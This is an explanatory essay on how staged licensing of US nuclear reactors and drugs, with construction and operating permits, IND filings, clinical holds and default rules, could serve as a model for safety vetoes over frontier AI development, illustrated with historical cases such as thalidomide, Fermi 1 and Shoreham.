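# Staged licensing of reactors and drugs as a model for safety vetoes in AI development

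## What staged licensing is and what a veto point does

Staged licensing requires a project to get several permissions, one after another, instead of a single approval at the end. A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor in the United States has traditionally needed one permission to build the plant and another to operate it. A company with a new drug needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test it in people and later, if the trials go well, approval to sell it.

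Proposals to treat AI the same way usually concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models near the highest capability yet reached. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, traces the idea of an "FDA for AI" back to 2017. In 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale and could revoke those licenses. Critics such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson think this would lead to technological stagnation. The institute worries instead that approval before release, though it puts the burden on companies, can become a box-ticking exercise, or that companies can capture the regulator.

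The comparison need not be exact to be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of the lessons do not require the two fields to be alike. Learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why, is also useful.

A gate is a point where a project may not continue without a decision. It is a veto point only if a named body can refuse to let the project continue and that refusal is binding. Many companies hold a launch meeting where the safety team speaks. If the chief executive can launch over the team's objections, the meeting is a gate, but the safety team has no veto.

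### Testing joined to a power of refusal

The FDA's system is a form of approval regulation. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines this as a regime in which a regulator requires a company to run tests before it takes some further step, then uses the results to decide whether the company may take all or part of that step. The regulator needs the power both to require tests and to refuse permission. If it couldn't require tests, it would have to decide based on whatever the company chose to send, and the company would have much less reason to run the tests properly if the regulator could never refuse.

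A veto has most of its effect before the regulator refuses anything. The regulator probably sets a higher bar than the firm would set for itself, so firms test more than they otherwise would, and in the way the regulator prefers. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies depend on a stream of future products, which gives even a very profitable firm a reason to stay on good terms with the agency. They also say that the system's main cost comes from the required experiments, not the agency's decision. The number of refusals is therefore weak evidence of whether a veto works, because an unused veto might be worthless or might be deterring hopeless applications.

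Disclosure, auditing and liability lack this link between test and permission. The disclosure rule in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government, but they did not need an official's approval to release a model. An auditor checks a company against a standard and reports the findings. These may embarrass the company, but it can still go ahead unless a law or contract makes the next step depend on them. Under liability, courts can make a company pay after somebody has been hurt. The prospect of paying deters some carelessness, though less so where the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay.

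None of these excludes the others. Drug companies face approval, inspections, reporting duties and lawsuits all at once.

### Why one decision is not enough

An early refusal costs little, but the reviewer has only a paper design for a reactor, or chemical data and animal results for a drug. A late refusal can rest on a finished plant or on trials in patients, but by then the company has spent most of the money and, for a drug, some people have already taken it.

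To save money overall, an early gate must save more on bad projects than it loses by stopping good ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 projects each cost 10 to plan and 90 to build, and 20 of them will turn out to be unacceptable. With a single gate at the end, the 20 bad projects waste 2,000. If a gate after planning catches half of them, ten stop at a cost of 10 each and ten run to the end at 100 each, so the waste falls to 1,100, a saving of 900. But if the early gate also mistakenly stops five good projects, each of which would have returned 200 more than it still had to spend, that loses 1,000, for a net loss of 100. The early gate would then have to be justified by the harm it avoids or by better early evidence.

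Splitting the approval also lets each stage produce evidence that the next one needs. Drug trials start by testing for basic toxicity in a few people, usually healthy ones, and the results help decide whether to test safety and effectiveness in larger groups of patients. With reactors, by contrast, the main expense comes during construction, before the plant contains any nuclear fuel that could endanger the neighbors, so the first permission mostly protects money and the second mostly protects people. Anyone copying these systems should ask which kind of loss comes first in their own project.

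### How drugs and reactors got their stages

American drug law first imposed a check at the point of sale and added checks on earlier stages later. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how this began. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug against streptococcal infections that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance before the company sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats.

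The law had not required toxicity tests or forbidden the sale of poisonous drugs. The FDA could seize the product only because its label used the word "elixir", which implied alcohol, and it contained none. Almost all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles. They recovered over 234 of the 240 gallons, so fewer than six gallons caused all the deaths. Ballentine notes that a few simple animal experiments would have revealed the danger.

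Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the next year. The act required manufacturers to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, according to *Part II* of the agency's own history.

This gate blocked the sale of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, because the FDA did not approve it. Yet *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that about 20,000 patients in the United States had taken the drug by 1962, in what amounted to an unregulated trial. The gate applied only to sales, so the company could give tablets to doctors without approval. The 1962 amendments addressed this gap by giving the FDA stricter control over trials and requiring patients' informed consent, as the FDA's *Part III* recounts. They also made companies show that a drug works.

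Commercial reactors were licensed in two stages from the start. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History* explains that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 first made commercial nuclear power possible and gave one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, the job of both encouraging the industry and regulating its safety. The Act also set up the separate permits, and the rule is now in the US Code's *Terms of licenses* and the sections that follow. An applicant first receives a construction permit. After completing the plant, the applicant must update its application, and the regulator issues an operating license only after finding that the builder has followed the application and that the plant will operate within the law. By 1961, a dispute over whether a construction permit requires the same safety finding as an operating license had reached the US Supreme Court. In 1992, Congress added a combined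 license, which covers building and operating but still requires checks before the reactor runs.

### What happens if nobody answers

Every gate with a deadline needs a default rule for what happens if the reviewer doesn't respond in time. For example, a school can let a child join a trip only if a parent signs a letter, or it can take every child unless a parent objects by Friday. If the parent never sees the letter, the child stays at school under the first rule and goes on the trip under the second.

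The 1938 drug law worked like the second letter. As the US Supreme Court described it in 1973, an application took effect automatically unless the government issued an order against it. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who reviewed thalidomide, described the practice in an oral history published by the FDA. If reviewers did not object within sixty days, whether because they had no objection or because they forgot, the company could start selling the drug. Somebody would remind them on the fifty-ninth day, but there was a standing fear that a reviewer would be "asleep at the switch", and Kelsey understood that this had happened once. The group had twelve or thirteen medical officers, several of them half-time.

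Kelsey held thalidomide back by repeatedly writing to the company that its application was incomplete. Under the rules, the drug would have gone on sale if the FDA had missed a single deadline. The application arrived in September 1960, and Kelsey, the chemist and the pharmacologist all found gaps in it. When the company sent more material, they found more gaps. Early in 1961 Kelsey came across a letter in a medical journal about nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for a long time. This led the reviewers to ask what it might do in pregnancy, and the company had no adequate data. Nobody at the FDA had predicted missing limbs, but the requests for evidence delayed the drug long enough for news of the deformities to arrive from Europe.

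The 1962 amendments reversed the default for drug sales, so a company now needs the regulator's explicit approval. It can still begin human trials if the regulator does not object within 30 days.

If a project must wait for approval, an overworked or timid reviewer can block a good product by doing nothing. Deadlines can ease this problem without treating a missed deadline as approval. In 2024, Congress added to the US Code a fast procedure for certain reactors, under which the Commission should decide within 25 months of accepting an application. If the Commission runs more than 90 days late, it must explain the delay to Congress, but the applicant still has no license.

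### The steps of AI development

Developing a frontier model takes roughly eight steps, though companies overlap and repeat them. The first is planning, when the company decides on the model's size, the data, the computers and the budget. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a gate at this step that would become stricter over time. Companies would first notify the government of a planned training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually perhaps need approval.

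The training run comes next. Computers adjust the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its behavior, and the developer saves copies called checkpoints along the way. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft designs, would require authorization before the run and would use checkpoints to estimate how the model's abilities are growing. It puts the cost of training the most capable models of the time at over $100 million and predicts a billion-dollar run by 2027. It also notes that the finished weights are a computer file, so anyone who steals the file has the model. Some of the risk therefore begins before the developer uses the model at all.

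After initial training, the developer makes the model usable by training it further to follow instructions, refuse certain requests and work with tools. This can change what the model does, so tests on an earlier checkpoint are not enough to establish how it will behave in use. Tests that leave out the software that will surround the model are not enough either.

The company then often uses the model for its own work, which is called internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a coding tool with access to a developer's own code and infrastructure. Outsiders can see a public release, but they may not know that internal use has begun.

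Limited access follows, perhaps for chosen testers or customers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions gradual release and hosted access among the options. With hosted access, the model stays on computers the company controls, so the company can watch how people use it and switch it off. General release opens the model to anyone who signs up. Some developers also publish the weights, which lets people run and modify their own copies that the developer cannot recall. Finally, updates can range from a corrected filter to more training, and may send the model through several of the earlier steps again.

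*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), one of the proposals that place gates at several points along this path, considers them at training, at the release of weights and at access through a company's servers. But according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, existing rules inherit from product regulation the assumption that duties begin when something reaches the market. American drug law was at about that point in 1938. A gate at general release can keep a dangerous model from the public, but by then the company has spent the training money and its own staff may have relied on the model for months.

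### A regulator or a board committee

A public regulator could hold a veto over these steps, and so could a risk committee of the company's board, a small group of directors who oversee dangers to the company and from its products.

A regulator's refusal legally binds every company in its jurisdiction, so a firm that must wait does not automatically lose ground to a less scrupulous domestic rival. The regulator can also punish dishonesty. The US Code, for example, allows the Commission to revoke a reactor license over a material false statement in the application. But a regulator may lack the information it needs. Carpenter and Ezell describe several ways this could happen with AI. The regulator might know about the laboratory but see only some of the tests, examine the original model but never the modified one, or not know that the laboratory exists. They contrast this with banking, where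 American agencies employed over 60,000 examiners in 2022. They doubt, at least for now, that AI meets the conditions that make approval regulation work for drugs.

A board committee can see more than an outside regulator, and sooner. It can ask for test results on the day they come in, question the engineers, and know about internal deployment before it starts. In practice, managers prepare most of what directors read, so this advantage is smaller than it looks unless the committee can get information without going through them. Both bodies can also miss a dangerous behavior when the tests fail to detect it.

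The committee's main weakness is that its power comes from the company's own rules, so whoever can change the rules can take that power away. *Certified Safe* cites press reports from 2024 that OpenAI was considering a structure its nonprofit board would not control, and that the company had pressed its safety team to rush testing to meet a launch date. A committee's refusal also binds only its own company while competitors carry on, which makes each refusal hard to defend to investors. For the committee to hold a veto point at all, the rules must specify which decision it controls, prevent management from overriding it, and establish whether the project waits if the committee has not answered by the launch date.

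## Licensing a nuclear reactor: the construction permit and the operating license

Part 50 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulations is the oldest American route to a reactor license, and it requires separate construction permits and operating licenses. *Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101* (Lutz and White, 2024) reports that 92 of the 94 commercial power reactors then running in the United States were licensed under Part 50.

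### From the application to the construction permit

Most applicants talk to the NRC's staff long before they apply. A company can submit a report on a single question, such as how it will test its fuel or analyze accidents, and get a formal safety finding that its later application can cite. About six months before filing, it can also show the staff its drafts and learn where the gaps are. Both steps are voluntary, but they are an inexpensive way to learn of the regulator's objections early.

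The application has three main parts. The preliminary safety analysis report describes the site, the proposed design, possible accidents and the defenses against them. An environmental report covers land, water, air and the alternatives to building. The financial part explains where the construction money will come from. The staff takes up to 30 days to check that the application is complete, then publishes it and invites anyone affected to ask for a hearing.

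Staff engineers then review the safety report and send the company written questions. Lutz and White note that these exchanges can drag on when the company misunderstands what the staff wants, and that the staff can sometimes save time by reading the company's working papers directly. The staff sets out its conclusions in a safety evaluation report and prepares a separate environmental review.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, reviews both the company's work and the staff's. It advises the commissioners in public reports but has no veto.

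The law requires a hearing on every construction permit, even if nobody objects. Until recently this hearing took about four months and included oral sessions. In July 2024 the Commission voted to conduct it in writing, which it expected to take eight weeks. If a neighbor, a state or a campaign group raises a specific objection, there may also be a contested hearing before a licensing board, usually made up of one lawyer and two technical judges. The losing side can appeal to the Commission. The commissioners vote on the permit after these steps.

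### Building while safety questions are still open

A preliminary design has holes in it, and the regulation numbered 10 CFR 50.35 tells the Commission what to do about them. FindLaw, a legal website, reproduces the current text. The Commission may issue the permit on incomplete information if it makes four findings:

- The company has described the design and identified the main features that protect the public.
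- The missing information can reasonably wait, and the company will supply it in the final safety report.
- Where a safety feature still needs research, the company has described it and will run a research program reasonably designed to settle the question.
- There is reasonable assurance that the answers will arrive by the latest completion date in the application, and that the plant can run at that site without undue risk to the public.

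Suppose a company wants to use a new kind of shutdown valve, untested at the reactor's working temperature. It may build the plant while a laboratory tests the valve, as long as it has described the tests to the Commission and they should be done before construction is. If the valve fails, the company owns a half-built reactor that it cannot run until it finds another design.

The permit therefore lets the company build but does not approve the safety of any particular feature. A company that wants more certainty can ask the Commission to approve a feature in the permit or in a later amendment, but it must then settle that part of the design early.

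Licensing in stages is hard to avoid when some of the evidence can come only from doing the work. A permit to start training an AI model would have the same problem, since nobody can test a model before it exists.

### The 1961 case and the pressure of money already spent

In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether the regulator could lawfully put off its main safety finding in this way. The Power Reactor Development Company had applied in January 1956 to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. The site was on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit and 30 from Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, granted a provisional permit that August without a public hearing, although its own advisory committee had been "at best noncommittal" about the reactor's safety.

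Three labor unions objected to the permit, but the Commission confirmed it in 1959 after long hearings. The Commission conceded that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material, but it expected research to settle this before the plant started up. The unions argued that the law required the same definite safety finding before construction as before operation, and an appeals court agreed.

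The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that Congress had plainly intended a step-by-step procedure. Under its regulation, the Commission considered only the "general type" of reactor at the permit stage, using information that everyone knew was incomplete. Brennan thought this made sense because reactors were changing quickly, and builders might solve a problem that looked unsolvable during construction. The majority also deferred to the Commission's reading of its own rules, which a congressional committee had seen applied many times without objecting.

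The unions feared that the Commission would not be able to ignore the company's enormous investment when it decided whether to let the reactor operate. Brennan answered that the Commission had no authority to consider the investment, and that the company had knowingly accepted the risk of losing all of it. Industry witnesses had complained to Congress about that risk in 1954, and Congress had left the bill unchanged.

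Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, did not believe the legal bar would hold. "When millions have been invested, the momentum is on the side of the applicant," he wrote, adding that no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant.

Douglas seems right that a company's investment would influence the commissioners, even if a rule forbade them to mention it in their reasons. When the evidence is doubtful, they may ask for another year of study of a paper design, but rejecting a finished plant on the same evidence means telling a company to write off a fortune. The majority's better argument was the practical one that if the regulator had to be certain before anyone built a new type of reactor, nobody would build one, and the regulator would never get the evidence it needed.

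The company finished its reactor, Fermi 1, and started it in 1963. In October 1966 a piece of zirconium came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted. The builders had added the zirconium late in the project as a safety measure. The operators shut the reactor down and nobody was hurt, but reviewers had missed the problem in two rounds of review.

### From the finished plant to full power

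During construction the company writes its final safety analysis report, which contains the complete design, the proposed operating limits and the results of any research it promised. The staff and the advisory committee review this report as they did the preliminary one. NRC inspectors visit the site to watch tests and examine the builder's quality assurance, the checks and records that show each weld, cable and pipe matches the design. The NRC usually holds a hearing at this stage only if somebody asks for one.

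The findings are much firmer than those for the permit. According to eCFR's *Issuance of operating license*, part of the government's online code of regulations, the Commission must find that:

- the company has substantially completed the plant in line with its permit, its application and the law
- the plant will operate in line with them too
- there is reasonable assurance that running it will not endanger the public
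- the company is technically and financially qualified, though an electric utility need not prove the financial part
- the company has met the rules on insurance and liability
- the license will not harm national defense or public health and safety.

A neighboring provision, *Issuance of operating license* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), slightly favors the builder. Once a company has built and tested a plant in compliance with its permit, the Commission "will" issue the license unless someone shows good cause against it. The plant must still wait for the Commission to make its findings, so the Commission's silence does not count as approval.

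The operating license permits the company to load fuel. Fresh uranium fuel is only mildly radioactive, but once the chain reaction starts, the reactor produces the dangerous material that a bad accident could release, and its parts become contaminated.

The rules allow a reactor to start up gradually. If a hearing is still in progress, the company can ask for permission to test the reactor at no more than 1 percent of full power, or to run it at a higher level below full power. Parties to the hearing may raise objections relevant to the requested operation. Low-power tests let operators check the control rods and instruments while the reactor holds little radioactive material that could escape. After full-power operation begins, 10 CFR 50.59 sets out which later changes need new permission.

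### What the operating-license stage caught

Three plants from the 1980s show what a late check can find, and how differently the matter can end.

In November 1982 the NRC ordered Cincinnati Gas & Electric to stop safety-related construction at its Zimmer plant in Ohio, which was about 97 percent complete. Quality assurance had broken down, and the company could not show from its records that many of the welds and materials met the design. Some of the early warnings came from a private detective whom the utility had hired to investigate time-card cheating, but the NRC had largely dismissed them after its first investigation. The owners had spent about $1.7 billion. When a review suggested that repairing and finishing the plant would bring the total above $3 billion, they gave up on nuclear power in January 1984 and converted Zimmer to a coal plant, which opened in 1991.

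Also in January 1984, a licensing board refused an operating license for Commonwealth Edison's two Byron reactors in Illinois, a project costing more than $3 billion, because it had no confidence in how contractors had checked their own work. No board had ever refused an operating license outright before. In May an appeal board sent the case back for more evidence, mainly from a large reinspection program. The licensing board was satisfied in October, and the first Byron reactor entered commercial service in 1985. The refusal delayed the company by about nine months but resulted in a much better-documented plant.

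The dispute over the Shoreham plant, on Long Island, was about whether nearby residents could be evacuated safely. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC required workable emergency plans for the area around every reactor. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that no plan could get its residents out safely, and the county and New York State refused to take part in one. The Long Island Lighting Company nevertheless got permission for low-power tests in 1985. In 1989 it agreed with the state to close the plant and sold it to a state authority for one dollar. The plant had cost about $5.5 billion and never produced commercial power. Because the low-power tests had contaminated the reactor, the state authority had to pay for a radioactive cleanup.

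Shoreham should not count as one of the NRC's refusals. In 1987 the Commission changed its rule so that it could accept a utility's own emergency plan when local governments would not cooperate. It granted Shoreham a full-power license in April 1989, when there was already an agreement to close the plant. New York State stopped the plant by using its control over electricity rates and refusing to help with an evacuation. This is close to what Douglas had predicted.

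Reviewers at the permit stage could not have found the bad workmanship at Zimmer or the poor inspections at Byron, because nobody had yet done the work. At most, a careful reviewer might have asked whether a utility with no nuclear experience could supervise a contractor. Shoreham is a mixed case. Long Island was just as narrow when the plant got its permit in 1973, so reviewers could have seen from a map that evacuation would be difficult, but they had no rule requiring them to consider it. Early reviewers also can't account for later changes in what the public and the regulator will accept.

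All three problems came to light after the companies had spent most of the money. Formal refusals that lasted were even rarer. In *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, a statistical history of American reactor licensing, Benson (2022) found that in every case that ended without a license, the utility had withdrawn. Douglas could have read this as proof of momentum, but it is also consistent with a working veto, since a company that expects a refusal has good reason to withdraw first, as Zimmer's owners did.

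### Whether longer reviews made reactors safer

Benson then tested whether reactors that spent longer in licensing ran more safely. He measured safety by the number of event reports each plant sent to the NRC. Plants must file one when, for example, a reactor shuts down unexpectedly, a safety system fails or the operators break one of the license's technical limits. Uniform reporting rules began in 1984, so the data run from that year to 2020. They cover 115 reactors and 45,235 monthly observations.

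The study mainly compared reactors operating in the same year and month. It also controlled for the reactor's age and size, the experience of its designer and builder, the politics of its state, who owned it, and how often similar reactors and others at the same site reported problems. These controls matter because the average number of reports fell from about five per reactor per month in the mid-1980s to about one every three months after 2001.

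A 1 percent longer operating-license review was associated with about 0.4 percent fewer reports. Reviews averaged 21 months for licenses granted before a 1971 court ruling that forced the regulator to do its own environmental studies, and 82 months for applications filed after it. A review 3.9 times as long is associated with 42 percent fewer reports, because the expected number of reports varied roughly as review time to the power of −0.4, and 3.9 to that power is about 0.58. At the average reporting rates, this would be about two fewer reports a month in the mid-1980s, but fewer than two a year since 2001.

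The length of the construction-permit review, by contrast, had no visible relation to later safety. Benson suggests applications at that stage contained too little detail for a long review to help. The most valuable design changes of the period, such as better emergency cooling, also applied to all reactors at once, so a comparison between reactors would not show their benefit. The lack of a visible relation is therefore only weak evidence that the permit stage was useless.

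Benson does not claim that long reviews caused the improvement, and the pattern has several other possible explanations. Review time is a poor measure of scrutiny. The two Watts Bar reactors in Tennessee, for example, took extraordinarily long to license because the owner had suspended construction. Owners of plants that finished late could also learn from accidents and mistakes elsewhere. Comparing only reactors whose operating-license applications arrived in the same year lowers the estimate from 0.4 to 0.27, but it remains statistically significant.

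The sample also leaves out plants that never ran, such as Zimmer and Shoreham. If long reviews drove out the worst projects, the remaining plants would look safer even if the reviews had improved none of them. That selection would still benefit the public.

Another bias works in the opposite direction, because a badly built plant probably attracts a longer review and has more incidents afterwards, which would hide some of the review's benefit. Adding controls for construction cost and total building time left the estimate at 0.4. Some older evidence also suggests that longer reviews reflected real scrutiny. Linda Cohen's 1979 study of construction permits, which Benson summarizes, found that objections about preventing or containing accidents were associated with 11 more months of review. Cohen blamed the delays mainly on the staff's own uncertainty about safety, since procedural maneuvers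 by opponents mostly failed.

The operating-license review probably made some reactors safer, but the 0.4 figure should not be written into law. There is no reason to expect a plant to improve just because its application waited another year. As Benson acknowledges, the reports are mostly about minor incidents. Severe accidents, the main reason for having a nuclear regulator, are too rare to study in this way.

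The costs of delay are easier to see. A company that has borrowed $2 billion at 10 percent, a plausible rate for the early 1980s, pays $200 million in interest for every year a finished plant stands idle. Customers may end up paying much of that interest.

When a reactor is delayed, other power stations must also make up for the missing electricity, and in those years many of them burned coal. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that air pollution from European coal power killed roughly 25 people per terawatt-hour. A large reactor running 60 percent of the time produces about 5 terawatt-hours a year. If coal replaced all of that at the European death rate, a year's delay would cause about 125 deaths. The American rate could be quite different, and some of the replacement power would have come from cleaner sources. Still, a year's delay could easily do more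 harm than good if it prevented only a few minor incidents, though preventing a meltdown near a city could justify many years of delay.

However, the staff reviewed operating-license applications while construction continued, so most of the 82 months were not delay in this sense. The review became expensive only if it continued after the plant was otherwise ready to run. A regulator can shorten that overrun by starting early and keeping pace with the builders, without asking fewer questions.

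### The combined license

The industry had long complained that a company could build a whole plant before learning whether it would be allowed to run it. NRC's *Early Site Permits; Standard Design Certifications; and Combined Licenses* (1989), the rule that created Part 52, allowed companies to settle most questions before construction. A company can get a site approved before it chooses a reactor, and a manufacturer can get a standard design certified for use at many sites. A combined license then covers both construction and operation.

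The late check remains as a list of "inspections, tests, analyses, and acceptance criteria" (ITAAC), which the company and the NRC agree on in advance. Each entry pairs something the company must do with the result it must get. For instance, the company might have to test a pipe and show that it holds at a stated pressure. The statute, which the legal database Casemine reproduces, requires the list to be "necessary and sufficient" for reasonable assurance that the company has built the plant and will run it in line with the license.

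Vogtle 3, in Georgia, was the first reactor to complete this procedure. The NRC issued its combined license in February 2012. The operator, Southern Nuclear, had 398 entries to complete. As it finished each one, it sent the NRC a notice explaining how it had met the criterion. NRC staff reviewed the notices and inspected some of the work directly. In 2021 inspectors found safety-related cables without the required separation from other cables, and the company had to correct the work.

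In the last steps, according to an internal NRC instruction, the staff sends the commissioners a memorandum on the state of the list, the inspections and the licensing work. It sends a final memorandum once it has completed its reviews and is prepared to find that the company has met every criterion. The NRC made that finding for Vogtle 3 in August 2022. Southern Nuclear loaded fuel in October, and the reactor entered commercial operation in July 2023, about seven years behind the original schedule. Vogtle 3 and 4 together cost more than $30 billion, compared with an early estimate of about $14 billion.

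The combined license reduced the risk that the regulator would reopen the basic design after the money had been spent, though it did not make building cheap or quick. Near the end of construction, an opponent who wants a hearing must show that the plant has failed or will fail one of the agreed criteria, and cannot reopen the question of whether the site or the design was a good idea. These criteria also give some protection against the momentum that worried Douglas, because it is harder to convince oneself that a failed pressure test was a success than to interpret a phrase such as "reasonable assurance" loosely.

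In exchange, the regulator gives up much of its freedom to respond to surprises. A danger left off the list in 2012 will not stop the plant from passing the list in 2022. The NRC can still use its general power to issue orders to stop an unsafe plant, but it then has to initiate the action. The company must submit a nearly complete design at the start and request amendments whenever construction shows that part of it won't work. This process therefore suits a reactor that has already been built several times better than a new design.

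Benson suspected that scrutiny before construction would matter more for plants with combined licenses. No such plant was running when the study appeared, and the two reactors that have since started at Vogtle are too few to test the idea.

### Where reactor licensing stands in late 2026

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write another set of rules, this time for advanced reactors. Those rules, Part 53, are now in force alongside the older two sets. Part 53 is meant to work for any reactor technology, while much of Part 50 assumes a reactor cooled by ordinary water. The stages are the same. According to the eCFR, applicants can still seek a construction permit, an operating license or a combined license. *10 C.F.R. § 53.1333* repeats the old rule on building while safety questions remain open almost word for word.

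The larger change concerns speed. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directed the NRC to set an 18-month limit for a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor. The agency was to enforce the limit by capping the fees it charges applicants, so a late review would cost the NRC money but would not give the company a license. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as telling the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. Congress had split up the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s partly because it thought the same agency should not both promote and police reactors.

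The order called for final rules by November 2026. The NRC's first major reactor rule under the order became final on October 22, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The rule lets companies use test results from government demonstration reactors if they explain how the commercial plant differs.

Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes a rule that came a week later. The rule is meant to finish most contested hearings in about a year. Hearings would start as soon as a board admits an objection, instead of waiting for the staff's technical review as they did before. This should save months, though opponents may have to argue before they see the staff's conclusions.

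In November the NRC also narrowed the advisory committee's job to novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The lakeside breeder reactor of 1956 would still have qualified for the committee's review.

The NRC's broader changes to reactor licensing were still proposals when the October rule became final. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) described a 553-page proposal in July, and the agency announced another wide set of changes in September. The NRC says its new hearing schedule does not change its safety standards. That may be true of the written standards, but a reviewer with a fixed deadline has less time to follow up an odd answer, and it will be years before anyone can compare how the plants run.

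Developers of new designs are using the two-step route again. In November the NRC (2026) issued its third construction permit of the year for an advanced reactor. The permit covers four gas-cooled reactors at a Dow site in Texas (World Nuclear News, *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant*, 2026). The Tennessee Valley Authority received a permit in September for a small water-cooled reactor at Clinch River (World Nuclear News, *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US*, 2026). Part 50 is attractive to such companies because they can start building before they have finished the design.

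TerraPower's plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming, is further along. The company applied for a construction permit in March 2024, began work on the non-nuclear parts of the site that June, and got the permit in early 2026. Like Fermi 1, the plant has a fast reactor cooled by liquid sodium. World Nuclear News' *TerraPower selects more suppliers for Natrium components* (2026) reports that the company had chosen another 12 suppliers by September. Later that month the project lost its lead contractor. *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project* (Bleizeffer, 2026) reports that TerraPower is looking for a replacement while construction continues, and still expects the plant to be in service in 2031.

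TerraPower will still need an operating license before it can load fuel.

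## Approving a drug: the investigational filing and the marketing application

A new drug can injure the first volunteer who takes it, when the company has spent only a small part of the development cost. The FDA's first gate therefore comes before the first human dose. Trials then expand in steps from a few dozen people to a few thousand, and the company needs the FDA's explicit permission before it can sell the drug.

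### Choosing the first dose

A company first tests the drug in cells and animals, usually a rodent and one other species, to learn which organs the drug damages and what dose is low enough to try in people. Nobody takes the drug at this stage, and the company doesn't need the FDA's permission to continue these tests.

FDA guidance from 2005 sets out a standard way to choose the first human dose. Suppose rats show no ill effects at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Small animals can usually tolerate more of a drug per kilogram than people can, so the company divides by about 6, which gives roughly 8 milligrams per kilogram. It then divides by at least 10 as a safety margin, so a 60-kilogram volunteer would start on at most about 48 milligrams.

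The safety margin between animal and human doses can fail. In a London trial in 2006, six healthy men received TGN1412, an antibody meant to adjust the immune system, at one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. All six developed organ failure within a day, though they survived. The antibody had activated human immune cells in a way that it did not in monkeys. The staff had also dosed the men only minutes apart, too soon to learn from the first man's reaction.

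Regulators now expect a pause after dosing the first volunteer. For riskier drugs, they also prefer to start from the smallest dose likely to have any effect, rather than the largest dose that seemed harmless in animals. The FDA issued draft guidance in June 2026 on estimating that dose with computer models, according to RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*.

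### Thirty days to object

To start a trial, the company files an investigational new drug application (IND). It contains the animal results, a description of how the company makes the drug, the plan for the trial and the qualifications of the doctors who will run it. American law normally forbids shipping an unapproved drug. eCFR's *Part 312—Investigational New Drug Application* exempts the drug from that rule once the IND is in effect, so that researchers can test it.

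The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the filing, even if the agency never replies. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026) explains that the FDA can end the wait early with a "safe to proceed" letter or stop the trial with a clinical hold. The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* defines a hold as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend a running one.

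This default rule matters because a busy agency might not read an application in time, and the trial could still lawfully start. The agency's drug center received 1,960 new INDs in 2025, according to FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*. If they arrive evenly through the year, about 160 are inside their 30-day window at any time.

An institutional review board, an ethics committee usually attached to a hospital or university, must also approve the trial and the form that volunteers sign. Its approval has to be explicit, even if the FDA does not respond, but the board usually has less expertise in toxicology than the FDA and sees fewer trials of similar drugs.

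The FDA needs a reason to put a trial on hold. In Phase 1, the first stage of human testing, it can object that volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, that the doctors are unqualified, or that the filing contains too little information to judge the danger. The FDA is mostly concerned with safety at this stage, so companies can run scientifically weak trials at their own expense. In later phases, it can also object that a trial is clearly too badly designed to answer its research question.

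According to NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024), a guide for companies, the director of the reviewing division usually orders a clinical hold, and a detailed explanation follows within 30 days. No new volunteers may receive the drug. Patients already taking it normally have to stop, unless the FDA decides that the possible benefit of continuing outweighs the risk.

A hold also reverses the default. The FDA is supposed to respond within 30 days after the company answers its objections, but the trial stays stopped until it does. A regulator that has found a specific problem therefore doesn't lose its veto by being slow.

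In fiscal year 2013 the FDA's drug center received 1,410 initial INDs and put 125 of them, 8.9 percent, on hold during the first 30 days. Manufacturing problems were the most common reason, ahead of problems with the trial plan and the animal safety tests. More than half of the held projects became active within a year, so most of these holds delayed a project until a problem was fixed, often one that a reviewer can check on paper, such as the purity of the drug.

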